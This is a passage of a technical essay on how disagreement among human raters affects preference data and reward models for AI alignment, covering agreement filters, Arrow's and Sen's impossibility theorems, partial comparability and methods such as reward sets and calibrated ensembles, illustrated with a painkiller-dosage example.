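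The team accepted that some of the differences came from individual preferences and not from misunderstandings. For the later HelpSteer3 dataset, Wang and colleagues say that a large remaining disagreement may mean the task was too subjective or raters had overlooked something important. A second look could resolve an oversight but not a difference in taste, and the filter discards both kinds of pair.

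Other projects use the word "consensus" for different rules. For its role-play data, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) used six experts and accepted a label if at least two agreed. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15 per cent of its samples because raters could not agree on which output was better. That is well below the 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues classed as diverging. One likely reason is that every *Omni-Reward* comparison came with a written criterion, and the team had already removed samples whose criteria were too vague or too specific. Its raters were also a small group of PhD students, who may have had more in common than most chatbot users.

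### What the surviving pairs leave out

Raters agree most often when one response is much better, so an agreement filter keeps a larger share of easy comparisons than of hard ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, five raters are unanimous 78 per cent of the time if one response leads by 3, but only 9 per cent if it leads by 0.41. In Gooding and Mansoor's example from the summary data, all 22 raters preferred a clear summary of a post about dating a separated man to a muddled one, but they split 11–11 between two reasonable summaries of a question about a road trip.

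Developers also need people least for easy comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor suggest generating these automatically and saving human raters for the difficult ones. With a strict filter, developers instead pay raters to judge difficult comparisons and then discard those judgements.

The filter also removes some subjects more than others. In the painkiller example, each surviving pair compares two answers with caveats. A reward model can learn from these pairs that well-explained caveats are better than confusing ones, but not whether an answer should have caveats at all. The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified suggest that the filter would mainly remove comparisons that depend on length, format, the reading of a vague prompt or, in MultiPref, how to refuse. Developers may still want the model to behave in a particular way in these cases, but the filtered data would contain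 little information about them.

Gooding and Mansoor tested the effect on reward models directly. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts: one with the highest-agreement pairs, one with the lowest-agreement pairs, one covering the full range of agreement, and one sampled at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons. The model trained on the full range was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

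They also compared the rewards with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation for the most accurate version of each model. A value of 1 means the rewards and the ratings put the summaries in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
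| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that models trained on high agreement risk learning superficial signs of quality. The high-agreement model's lower scores for coherence and relevance fit that conclusion, but it did best on factual consistency, which is not a superficial quality. Chance may also explain much of the difference between models. By the paper's own account, the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement as the full-range set, yet the models trained on them had correlations with factual consistency of 0.69 and 0.35. The accuracy test also somewhat favoured the full-range model, because randomly chosen test pairs include contested ones. The poor result for the model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs is more convincing, since it had the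 lowest correlation on all four qualities. This suggests that contested pairs are poor training data by themselves, even if they are useful in a mixture.

All four sets were the same size, but filtering in practice also shrinks the dataset. Ali and colleagues did not correct for size. They trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings from their survey using direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They compared five ways of handling disagreement by how much each reduced the toxicity of the models' output, as scored by GPT-4o-mini.

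| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Full agreement only | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement gave by far the worst results, but it also left little training data. If toxicity ratings differed about as often as the others, only roughly 260 of the 1,761 responses had unanimous ratings. The study therefore can't separate the effect of losing contested cases from that of having less data.

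Comparing averaging with using only the first rater is more informative, because both methods should give one rating for every response. Averaging reduced toxicity by over 50% more, so the other raters' scores contained useful information even when they disagreed with the first. Ali and colleagues take such results as evidence that disagreement is a signal worth keeping. But averaging could also produce these results merely by cancelling out careless scores. The benefit would then come from having several raters per response, not from what the dissenters believed.

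## What collective choice theory proves about unranked pairs

Ranking only where all raters agree leaves A, the bare figure, unranked against B, the answer with caveats. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 largely rules out a voting rule that could fill such gaps without siding with one group of raters or letting votes about C and D decide the order.

### Arrow's theorem

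Arrow studied rules that turn several people's rankings into one. For at least two raters and three responses, his conditions are:

1. The rule works whatever complete and transitive rankings the raters hold.
2. Its result is always a complete ordering.
3. If every rater prefers one response to another, the rule ranks it higher.
4. The ranking of two responses depends only on how the raters rank those two.
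5. No rater is a dictator, meaning someone whose every preference becomes the group's ranking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that no rule satisfies all five conditions, though each looks modest. The fourth is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short. The methods in the earlier sections avoid this result in different ways.

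| Method | How it escapes |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Gives no ordering when majorities form a cycle |
| Reward model trained on majority labels | Breaks independence |
| Reward model trained on pooled labels | Breaks independence |
| Averaged scores | Uses more information than rankings |
| Unanimity ordering | Leaves contested pairs unranked |

Pooled labels broke independence when raters 1 and 2 falsely ranked B last. All five raters still ranked A and B in the same order as before, but the group's ranking of the two reversed. Majority labels can also break independence. In the cycle among X, Y and Z, all three responses tie. If rater 3 moves Z from first place to last, X beats both of the others and ranks above Y, although every rater still ranks X and Y in the same order.

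In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) attributes the impossibility chiefly to combining independence with what he calls fixity, which means that one underlying ranking determines the choice from any set of available options. A reward model has fixity because it scores each response without reference to the others. Developers who fit one to ordinary comparisons therefore usually give up independence, whether or not they mean to.

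### Treating disagreement as a tie

Developers could keep independence by relaxing the second condition. Sen's Pareto-extension rule (1970) ranks every pair but does not require ties to be transitive. It ranks y at least as high as y′ if some rater prefers y or if no rater prefers y′, so the two tie whenever some raters prefer y and others prefer y′.

In the painkiller example, A ties with both B and C, yet B ranks above C. "Better than" is still transitive, so the rule never produces a cycle. But "tied with" is not transitive, so no reward model can reproduce this result.

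The small-improvement test shows that these unranked pairs are not ties between equally good answers. All five raters would prefer a tidier version of A to the original, but it would still be unranked against B because raters 4 and 5 would still put it below B.

Suppose developers want to rank every pair (allowing ties), keep "better than" transitive, respect unanimity and independence, and count all raters equally. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proves Sen's result that the only rule meeting these conditions is to follow the raters where they all agree and call every other pair a tie. Giving some raters more power than others does not help much, because a single group of raters still decides every pair on which it is unanimous, and any pair that divides the group is a tie. Gibbard (2014) proves this in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*,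 a paper he first wrote in 1969.

Gibbard calls this arrangement a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the rule that let a single deputy in the old Polish parliament block legislation. He considers it "vastly unsatisfactory". If the group includes every rater, any disagreement produces a tie, and if it includes only some, the others matter only when the group has no strict preference of its own.

Developers could relax transitivity further and require only that "better than" never forms a cycle. But Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, prove that when there are more responses than raters, some rater can still veto at least a certain number of pairs. The share of pairs that some rater can veto approaches 100 per cent as the number of responses grows without limit.

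### Giving up completeness

The other option is to keep transitivity and let the rule leave pairs unranked. Weymark proved that if such a rule still accepts any rankings from the raters and respects unanimity and independence, exactly one group of raters has the power both to decide rankings and to block them. If all its members prefer one response to another, the rule ranks that response higher. If any two members have opposite preferences, the rule leaves the pair unranked.

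When all raters count equally, swapping two raters cannot change the result, so the group must include everyone. Weymark also requires y to rank above y′ if at least one rater prefers y and none prefers y′, even if the other raters find the two responses equally good. The only rule left is the version of the unanimity ordering that allows for ties.

The painkiller example shows why. Suppose a rule of this kind ranked A above or level with B. All five raters prefer B to C, so by transitivity A would also rank above C. But only raters 1, 2 and 3 prefer A to C, so they would overrule the other two.

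Weymark's proof uses a lemma to generalize this one victory. Suppose a group gets y ranked above y′ although everyone else prefers y′. Now let the group rank y above y′ and y′ above a third response, y″, while everyone else prefers y′ to both. The rule puts y above y′ because the group wins that pair, and y′ above y″ because everyone agrees. By transitivity, y ranks above y″, whatever the others think of that pair. Repeating the argument gives the group the same power over every pair.

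Raters 1, 2 and 3 could therefore decide every pair, and since all raters count equally, any other three could too. The rule would then be majority rule, which can produce cycles, but this rule has to be transitive. So A cannot rank above B or tie with it.

The same argument rules out putting B above A. Suppose raters 1, 2 and 3 rank A first, another response W second and B third, while raters 4 and 5 rank B first, A second and W third. Each rater's preference between A and B is unchanged, so by independence B would still rank above A. Everyone prefers A to W, so B would also rank above W, although only raters 4 and 5 prefer it. Any two raters could then decide every pair of responses, and two pairs of raters who disagreed would impose opposite rankings, so the rule has to leave A and B unranked.

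Weymark's theorem implies a trade-off between how many raters hold a veto and how many pairs the rule can rank. If the population splits 60–40 on a pair, a group of five raters with vetoes ranks it 9 per cent of the time and a group of three 28 per cent of the time. A single rater, who is Arrow's dictator, always ranks it. Developers who remove raters for often disagreeing with the rest are moving towards dictatorship, since they rank more pairs by giving fewer people a say.

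### Using the strength of preferences

Arrow's theorem assumes that one person's preferences cannot be compared with another's. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow stated his conclusion on the condition that "we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility" (quoted in Dourado). Developers who can make such comparisons have a third way to avoid that conclusion.

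Weymark cites Sen's proof that Arrow's theorem still holds when people give scores, if a point from one person can't be compared with a point from another. Independence allows the rule to use only each rater's scores for the two responses being compared. If a rater's scale could have any size, a lead of 4 points means no more than a lead of 1, so the rule can use only the order of the two scores. Standardising each rater's scores avoids this problem, but it also uses their scores for other responses, which breaks independence.

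In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) looked for a middle way between treating people's welfare as fully comparable and treating it as not comparable at all. His best-known example is the burning of Rome. We can say that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained without knowing exactly how to compare his pleasure with their suffering.

Sen's method gives each person a weight but does not require anyone to know the exact weights. Developers specify a set of admissible weights and rank y at least as high as y′ if

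Σ wᵢ · (sᵢ(y) − sᵢ(y′)) ≥ 0 for every admissible choice of weights

where sᵢ(y) is the score that rater i gives y and wᵢ is how much a point from that rater counts. If some admissible weights favour y and others favour y′, the pair stays unranked. The result is transitive, because if y leads y′ and y′ leads y″ under every choice of weights, the two leads add up to a lead for y over y″.

In the first set of scores, raters 1, 2 and 3 each put A ahead of B by 1 point, and raters 4 and 5 each put B ahead by 4. The weighted lead of B is therefore

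4(w₄ + w₅) − (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Suppose developers accept any positive weights as long as no rater's point counts more than k times another's. The weights least favourable to B are then k for raters 1, 2 and 3 and 1 for raters 4 and 5, which give B a lead of 8 − 3k. B ranks above A if k is no more than 8/3, or about 2.67. If k is larger, some of the accepted weights favour A and others favour B, so the two are incomparable.

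The same calculation ranks all four responses, using the wide-range scores for C and D from the discussion of standardising.

| Limit k | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| 1 | B first, A and C tied, D last |
| Above 1, up to 2.25 | B above A and C, both above D; A and C unranked |
| Above 2.25, up to 2.67 | B above A; B above C above D; A unranked against C and D |
| Above 2.67 | B above C above D; A unranked against all three |

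The first row is ordinary averaging, since all raters have the same weight. The last row is the unanimity ordering. Developers also get this ordering if they allow every positive weight, whatever the scores, because one dissenter's weight can always be large enough to reverse the sum. The rows in between rank some of the pairs that raters disagree on and leave others unranked.

Sen's method does not determine k, so developers need evidence about how differently raters use the scale. If they suspect that raters 4 and 5 exaggerate fourfold, as in the comparison of wide and narrow scores, k must be at least 4, and A and B stay unranked. If test items scored by all raters suggest that no rater's points are worth more than twice another's, k can be 2, and B ranks above A. With the narrow scores, A ranks above B, but only for k up to 1.5.

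Wojtowicz and colleagues use strength of preference differently. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and maximise total welfare subject to limits on the harm to any individual or group. In the first set of scores, requiring every rater to give the chosen answer at least 2 would exclude A, since raters 4 and 5 each give it 1. This requirement treats a score of 1 as equally bad whoever gives it, so it needs a stronger comparison between people than Sen's method does.

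Developers who can compare scores fully may still disagree about how much to favour the people who are worst off. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, describe incomplete rankings for this case. They require, among other things, that raising one person's welfare without lowering anyone else's is an improvement, and that moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is never a change for the worse. Their criterion is a set of functions of the form

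Σ g(sᵢ(y))

where each g increases with the score but rises less steeply at higher scores, or at least no more steeply. One response is at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees. A more sharply curved g gives more priority to low scores.

Suppose all five raters score a bland answer E at 2, while A keeps its scores of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1. A wins by 14 to 10 when the scores are simply added. If each score s is first transformed by g(s) = −1/s, which gives much more weight to low scores, E wins by −2.5 to −2.75. If the set includes both functions, A and E are unranked. But in the first set of scores, B beats A under every function that Miyagishima and Yoshida allow, so the dispute about inequality does not affect that comparison, though the dispute about raters' scales still does.

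### Sen's liberal paradox

Some choices seem to belong to one person, no matter how many others object. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, asks whether a collective decision can respect both such choices and unanimous preferences. His example involves two people he calls Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
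|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude wants nobody to read a book, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd wants to read it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. If each may decide whether he himself reads the book, "nobody" ranks above "Prude", and "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so the ranking is circular and every option has another ranked above it.

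Sen proved that no rule can accept every possible set of preferences, respect unanimity, and give at least two people the final say over one pair each. Leaving contested pairs unranked does not solve this problem, because these two people's decisions and the unanimous preference already determine the ranking of all three pairs.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to reward modelling and concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". His argument does not establish this, because his version of Arrow's theorem requires unanimity, independence and transitivity but not a complete group ranking. The unanimity ordering satisfies all three conditions and has no dictator, so the theorem is false in that form. Adding completeness makes it true, and reward models do produce complete orderings.

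Even the repaired theorem does not support Mishra's claim that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically. Arrow proved that no rule meets all the conditions, but dropping one may leave exactly one rule. For example, if developers drop completeness and count all raters equally, the unanimity ordering is the only rule left, by Weymark's theorem.

Mishra's example for Sen's theorem has two raters and three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets rater B decide between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3, which gives the order 2, 3, 1. The raters agree only in ranking 3 above 1, and this order does the same, so it does not conflict with unanimity, although Mishra says it does.

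The example also gives both rights to rater B, while Sen's theorem needs two people with rights. Letting rater A decide between 1 and 3 could produce the paradox, but only if rater B ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3, which would mean that someone who rejects the claim that the party is fascist put that claim first.

Mishra makes two recommendations that are sounder than his argument. He asks developers to disclose their voting rules, which is sensible because the same five rankings put A first under majority labels and B first under pooled labels. He also recommends separate models for narrower groups of users, which let one user have caveats without imposing them on another. Sen's conflict can still arise when people care about what others receive, as raters 4 and 5 do if they think nobody should get a bare figure.

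### From elections to reward models

Theorems about elections do not apply directly to a trained reward model, which has to score an unlimited number of responses based on a few comparisons by a sample of people. Dai and Fleisig point out that some familiar conditions, such as requiring a rule to produce a single winner without ties, have no clear meaning in this setting.

Other conditions need a new form. Dai and Fleisig treat each prompt and response together as one option, a, and restate unanimity for a scoring function f:

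f(a) − f(a′) > ε whenever every person in the population values a above a′ by more than ε

The margin ε lets us ignore differences too small to matter. The condition covers people who never rated anything and responses that nobody judged, so developers cannot verify it by checking the training data.

Unanimity among a few raters is weak evidence of unanimity in the population. Even if 45 per cent of people disagreed with the majority, five randomly chosen raters would all side with the majority 5 per cent of the time. To be similarly confident that no more than 10 per cent disagree, developers would need about 29 raters who all agree. A panel's unanimity ordering is only an estimate of the ordering developers would get by asking everyone.

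Dai and Fleisig also assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. This limits the rankings people can hold, whereas Arrow's first condition allows any ranking. For example, if one response's features are halfway between those of two others, nobody can rank it above both.

But this restriction does not remove the conflict. If three responses do not lie on a line in feature space, each of their six possible rankings results from some choice of weights. Independence makes the group's ranking of these three depend only on how people rank them, so Arrow's theorem applies to the three by themselves. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) models a population from a finite sample of people and issues. It also finds impossibility results, along with results on how well a rule generalises from the sample.

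The theorems are also worst-case results. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule breaks one of the conditions for some set of rankings, but it doesn't show that developers will often encounter such rankings. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that worst-case guarantees can be too pessimistic about systems trained on realistic data. The guarantees can also be too optimistic when the data later change or people act strategically. An and Du suggest using the classical conditions to design training losses and to audit the finished model. An auditor could change votes about C and D, retrain the model, and measure how often the ranking of A and B changes.

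### Whether to accept the gaps

Some researchers would accept incomplete rankings even without Arrow's theorem. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks that AI systems might escape Arrow's theorem, partly because it assumes that one person's preferences cannot be compared with another's. He is more worried by theorems in population ethics, which compares populations that differ in size and welfare. These theorems show that several strong moral intuitions together rank possible populations in a circle, so no complete ordering can satisfy them all.

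Eckersley proposes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives use objectives that leave some outcomes unranked, or that assign probabilities to different complete orderings. He argues that learning from human feedback does not avoid the problem if the trained network still outputs a complete ordering. In his view, a rater who fails to choose may be torn between aims that cannot be traded off, though developers usually interpret the failure as indifference or lack of knowledge.

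He also proves that removing a cycle requires at least two gaps. If developers leave only Z and X unranked in the cycle among X, Y and Z, they still rank X above Y and Y above Z, so by transitivity they must rank X above Z after all. Leaving two pairs unranked would work, but the choice of which pair to keep would be arbitrary, because each has a 2–1 majority. The unanimity ordering avoids that choice by leaving all three pairs unranked.

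Sen makes a more practical case for accepting gaps, which Miyagishima and Yoshida draw on. He argues that an incomplete ordering can settle a real decision when people don't fully agree. With a limit of k = 2 in the painkiller example, A and C are unranked but B ranks above both, so developers looking for the best answer don't need to settle the dispute about A and C. They learn less from the unanimity ordering, although they can still reject C and D.

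One objection is that unanimity favours whatever the model already does. Suppose the language model writes A nine times as often as B before training. If developers respond to the unranked pair by rewarding neither answer over the other, the model will keep writing A nine times as often. Raters 4 and 5 can block a collective ranking of A above B, but they cannot get B ranked above A, so the answer they consider dangerous remains the usual one. If the model had written B more often at the start, the same votes would have preserved that tendency. The bias comes from leaving the model unchanged when a pair is unranked, which the ordering itself does not require.

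The other objection is that unanimity gives every rater a veto. Partial comparability limits this veto. Suppose four raters each put y ahead by 1 point, one rater prefers y′, and k is 2. The dissenter can keep the pair unranked only if she puts y′ ahead by more than 2 points, because a smaller gap, even at double weight, cannot outweigh the other four. However, she can restore her veto by exaggerating, since a five-point scale lets her report a gap of 4.

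## Training a reward model when some pairs are unranked

Unanimity and partial comparability both leave gaps in the raters' ranking, but ordinary training fills them. Suppose developers delete every contested pair from the painkiller data, leaving only B over C, B over D and C over D. The trained reward model still ranks A, the bare figure, against the others. Ties aside, A could take any of four places in the order B, C, D, and the raters' opinions of A don't affect which one it gets.

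### Where a dropped response ends up

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features of a response.

| Response | Has caveats | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

The three remaining comparisons pair responses that differ only in clarity. Training on them raises the weight on clarity, w, but doesn't change the weight on caveats, v, which determines where A ranks.

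| Caveat weight | Place of A |
|---|---|
| v below 0 | Above B |
| v between 0 and w | Between B and C |
| v between w and 2w | Between C and D |
| v above 2w | Below D |

If developers start training from random weights, v keeps its random starting value. If they penalise large weights, v shrinks to zero and A and B get the same reward. If the model could set each response's reward independently, a penalty on large rewards would set A's reward to zero, the same as C's.

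In a real dataset, comparisons on other prompts also affect the caveat weight, v. If all five raters prefer answers that include a warning about mixing cleaning products, training on those comparisons raises v and lowers A's rank. The raters' agreement about cleaning products then determines how the reward model ranks the painkiller answers they disagreed about. A v of 0.41 would give B the same lead over A as a 3–2 vote in B's favour.

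If rewards are weighted sums of features, developers can check whether the data determine the order of an unranked pair. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, point out that a linear program can find weights that satisfy a list of comparisons or establish that none exist. The program requires the rewards to satisfy r(y) ≥ r(y′) + 1 whenever the list puts y above y′. Developers could run it twice on the remaining pairs, adding A over B the first time and B over A the second. Both runs find weights in this example, so the data don't determine the order of A and B.

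The alternatives to dropping contested pairs treat A differently and need different data.

| Method | What happens to A | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Drop contested pairs | Gets an arbitrary place | Several raters per pair |
| Label them as ties | Ranks below B, level with C | Several raters per pair |
| Train a set of reward functions | Stays unranked | Rater identifiers and many labels from each rater |
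| Train a distribution of rewards | Gets a place, perhaps with a warning | Individual labels or scores |
| Train a calibrated ensemble | Ranks first in 60% of the ensemble and last in 40% | The vote share for each pair |

### Labelling contested pairs as ties

Developers can keep a contested pair and count it as half a point for each response. By the Borda theorem, training then ranks responses by their total points. B gets 2.5 points, A and C get 1.5 each, and D gets 0.5. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.29 for B, 0 for A and C, and −1.29 for D.

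A now ranks below B, although the developers meant to leave the pair open. B's lead over A is also larger than the 0.78 it had with pooled labels, because the tie labels discard the raters' three-to-two vote for A. The model predicts that 78 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share labelled as ties. For a small Llama model, accuracy on held-out pairs was 92.2 per cent without ties and 93.4 per cent when a quarter or a half of the pairs were ties. There was no clear gain on a separate benchmark, where accuracy was 76.6 per cent without ties and between 75.5 and 77.5 per cent with 25 to 75 per cent ties. When every pair was a tie, accuracy on the held-out pairs fell to 34.3 per cent, because a model can then fit the data perfectly by giving all responses the same reward. The labels came from another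 reward model, so these results do not show what happens when developers use ties to represent disagreement between people.

Some researchers add a probability of a tie to the Bradley-Terry model. This doesn't solve the problem with A, because that probability depends only on the difference between two rewards and is highest when they are equal. A's reward cannot equal both B's and C's if B ranks above C.

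A gentler approach is to demand a smaller reward gap on contested pairs. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtract a margin m from the reward difference in the loss:

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − m), where m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

Here k of n judgements favour one of the responses. A unanimous vote gives m = 1 and a 3–2 vote gives m = 0.2, so training pushes the rewards further apart when everyone agrees. But each pair still has a winner, and with majority labels A would rank first as before.

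Collecting several human judgements for each pair was too expensive, so the team used a language model to generate ten per pair. On 106 test pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of the vote from 0.57 to 0.63. With so few pairs, the improvement could be due to chance.

### Sets of reward functions

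To keep A unranked after training, developers can use a reward set R, which contains several reward functions, and define the ranking as follows:

y is at least as good as y′ if and only if r(y) ≥ r(y′) for every r in R

Economists call this a multi-utility representation. Every incomplete ordering of a finite set of responses has one. It can be built from one function for each response z, which gives any response y a value of 1 if y is at least as good as z and 0 otherwise. If y is at least as good as y′, transitivity ensures that no function gives y a lower value than y′. If y is not at least as good as y′, the function for y′ gives y a lower value, because it gives y a 0 and y′ a 1.

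The painkiller example needs only two functions, one for each group of raters. The first ranks the responses A, B, C, D, and the second ranks them B, C, D, A.

The obvious way to learn such a set is to train one function per rater, which requires a rater identifier on every label and a lot of data from each person. If 100 raters provide 50,000 labels, each function has only 500 on average. The functions can share all of a neural network except the last layer, but a last layer with 4,096 features still has 4,096 weights to fit to those 500 labels. Errors in the functions also leave undisputed pairs unranked, as raters' mistakes do under the unanimity rule.

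Developers could pool data from raters who share traits such as age or country. However, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

The linear program lets developers do without identifiers. They can take R to be all the weights that satisfy the unanimous pairs, and rank a new pair only if all of those weights rank it the same way. If each rater's ranking follows from some choice of weights, R contains those weights, so the method never ranks a pair on which the raters disagree. It will leave some pairs unranked even though the raters agree on them, because R also contains weights that no rater holds.

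### A distribution of rewards for each response

Developers can also train a reward model to give each response a spread of possible rewards, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did, and treat a wide spread as a sign that raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained two models of this kind; their ordinary reward models could not detect contested pairs.

Their mean-variance model predicts an average reward μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The difference between two rewards then has a normal distribution with average μ − μ′ and variance

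s² + s′² − 2ρ·s·s′

The correlation ρ is higher for pairs that more raters called a tie. Differences of up to 0.5 in either direction count as ties, those between 0.5 and 1.5 as slight preferences, and larger ones as significant preferences. Training adjusts μ and s so that the predicted shares of these labels match the raters' labels as closely as possible. The team flagged a pair as contested when the difference in averages was small compared with the two standard deviations.

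The classification model predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It flags a response if the predicted chances of a 1 and a 5 are both high.

The table shows how accurately each model predicted individual raters' choices and how well it detected strongly contested pairs. The detection measure is the AUROC introduced earlier, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

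| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.16 over ordinary reward models in detecting disagreement, but part of that gain arises because the ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing. The best scores are 0.115 and 0.148 above chance, a real but modest ability. If developers used the classification model to flag 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, about the share that are strongly contested, they would catch only about 27 per cent of the strongly contested pairs. This estimate assumes that the model's disagreement scores are normally distributed,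 with equal spread for strongly contested pairs and the rest.

Another, more basic problem is that raters disagree about pairs of responses, while the spread belongs to a single response. The following values fit the painkiller rankings.

| Raters | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Raters disagree only about pairs that include A, yet the values for A have no spread, while those for B and C have a large spread. All the raters prefer B to C, but a model that treated the two rewards as independent normal distributions would predict that only 61 per cent do. The correlation ρ addresses this during training, but Zhang and colleagues do not use it when they apply their model to new pairs.

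### Ensembles that reproduce the vote

An ensemble of reward functions can represent disagreement about pairs directly. Halpern and colleagues give each function r_j in the ensemble a weight α_j, with the weights adding up to 1, and let the functions vote:

p̂(y, y′) = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(y) > r_j(y′)]

They call the ensemble ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p)² over pairs is at most ε, where p is the share of people who prefer y to y′. In the painkiller example, giving 60 per cent of the weight to the ranking A, B, C, D and 40 per cent to B, C, D, A matches the vote share on every pair, so the error is zero. The best single ranking puts A first and has an error of 0.08, because it is off by 0.4 on three of the six pairs.

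Calibration doesn't require rater identifiers, but without them the ensemble may not match any real group of people. If half the raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them in reverse, the raters split evenly on every pair. They also split evenly if half rank them X, Z, Y and the other half reverse that order, so the vote shares don't reveal whether Y or Z is the compromise. Halpern and colleagues therefore accept any calibrated ensemble and do not try to recover the raters' actual rankings.

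A small ensemble can be enough. If developers could draw k people at random and use their exact rankings, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of people who prefer one response to the other. This is at most 1/(4k), so some ensemble of 25 functions has an average squared error of 0.01 or less, however many people and responses there are. Finding a good ensemble is harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for one prompt with known vote shares, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

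In practice, each ensemble is built one reward model at a time, with each model trained on the error that remains. The ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single ranking, but a single ranking is easy to beat because it predicts that everyone agrees on every pair. A Bradley-Terry model's probabilities are a fairer comparison. In the painkiller example, the model trained on pooled labels has an error of 0.041, about half that of the best ranking.

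Halpern and colleagues also worry that an ensemble might include extreme views, and prove that developers can remove outliers with only a limited loss of calibration. A reward function is an outlier if its rate of disagreement with the population exceeds a limit, which is β times the lowest rate any reward function can achieve, plus an allowance for calibration error. This β is at least 2 and is separate from the training strength. The ranking that puts A last disagrees with a random rater on 30 per cent of pairs, which is less than twice the 20 per cent for the ranking that puts A first, so it is not removed. When people disagree a lot, the limit can exceed 100 per cent, and the rule then removes nothing.

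Developers can also use a calibrated ensemble as a reward set by ranking a pair only when all members of the ensemble agree. In the painkiller example, this gives the unanimity ordering. But a small ensemble can leave out small groups. If developers draw 25 people at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that the sample includes nobody from a group that makes up 4 per cent of the population. The ensemble could then agree on a pair that people in that group would rank differently.

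### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

So far, training has kept B above C, as all five raters want, but even this is not guaranteed when a model computes rewards from features. Ge and colleagues prove that if rewards are weighted sums of features, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over all comparisons can rank a response below one that every rater likes less. The same holds for a wide range of other convex losses. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say that the theorem still holds after correcting it.

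The original example uses six responses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four are enough. The example below adapts its construction to five raters. Raters 1, 2 and 3 care only about directness, and raters 4 and 5 only about caution. M+ is a slightly improved version of M.

| Response | Directness | Caution | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
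| J | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| K | 20 | 40 | 0.21 |
| M | 0 | 96 | 0.00 |
| M+ | 1 | 100 | −0.01 |

All five raters prefer M+ to M, because M+ is both more direct and more cautious. They split three to two on the other five pairs. The rewards in the last column minimise the pooled Bradley-Terry loss over all six pairs, and M+ gets a lower reward than M.

The model has only two weights, and the contested pairs largely determine them. In each of these pairs, the response that most raters prefer is much less cautious, so caution gets a weight of −0.0030 per point. Directness gets 0.0021 per point. M+ gains 0.002 for its extra point of directness and loses 0.012 for its four extra points of caution.

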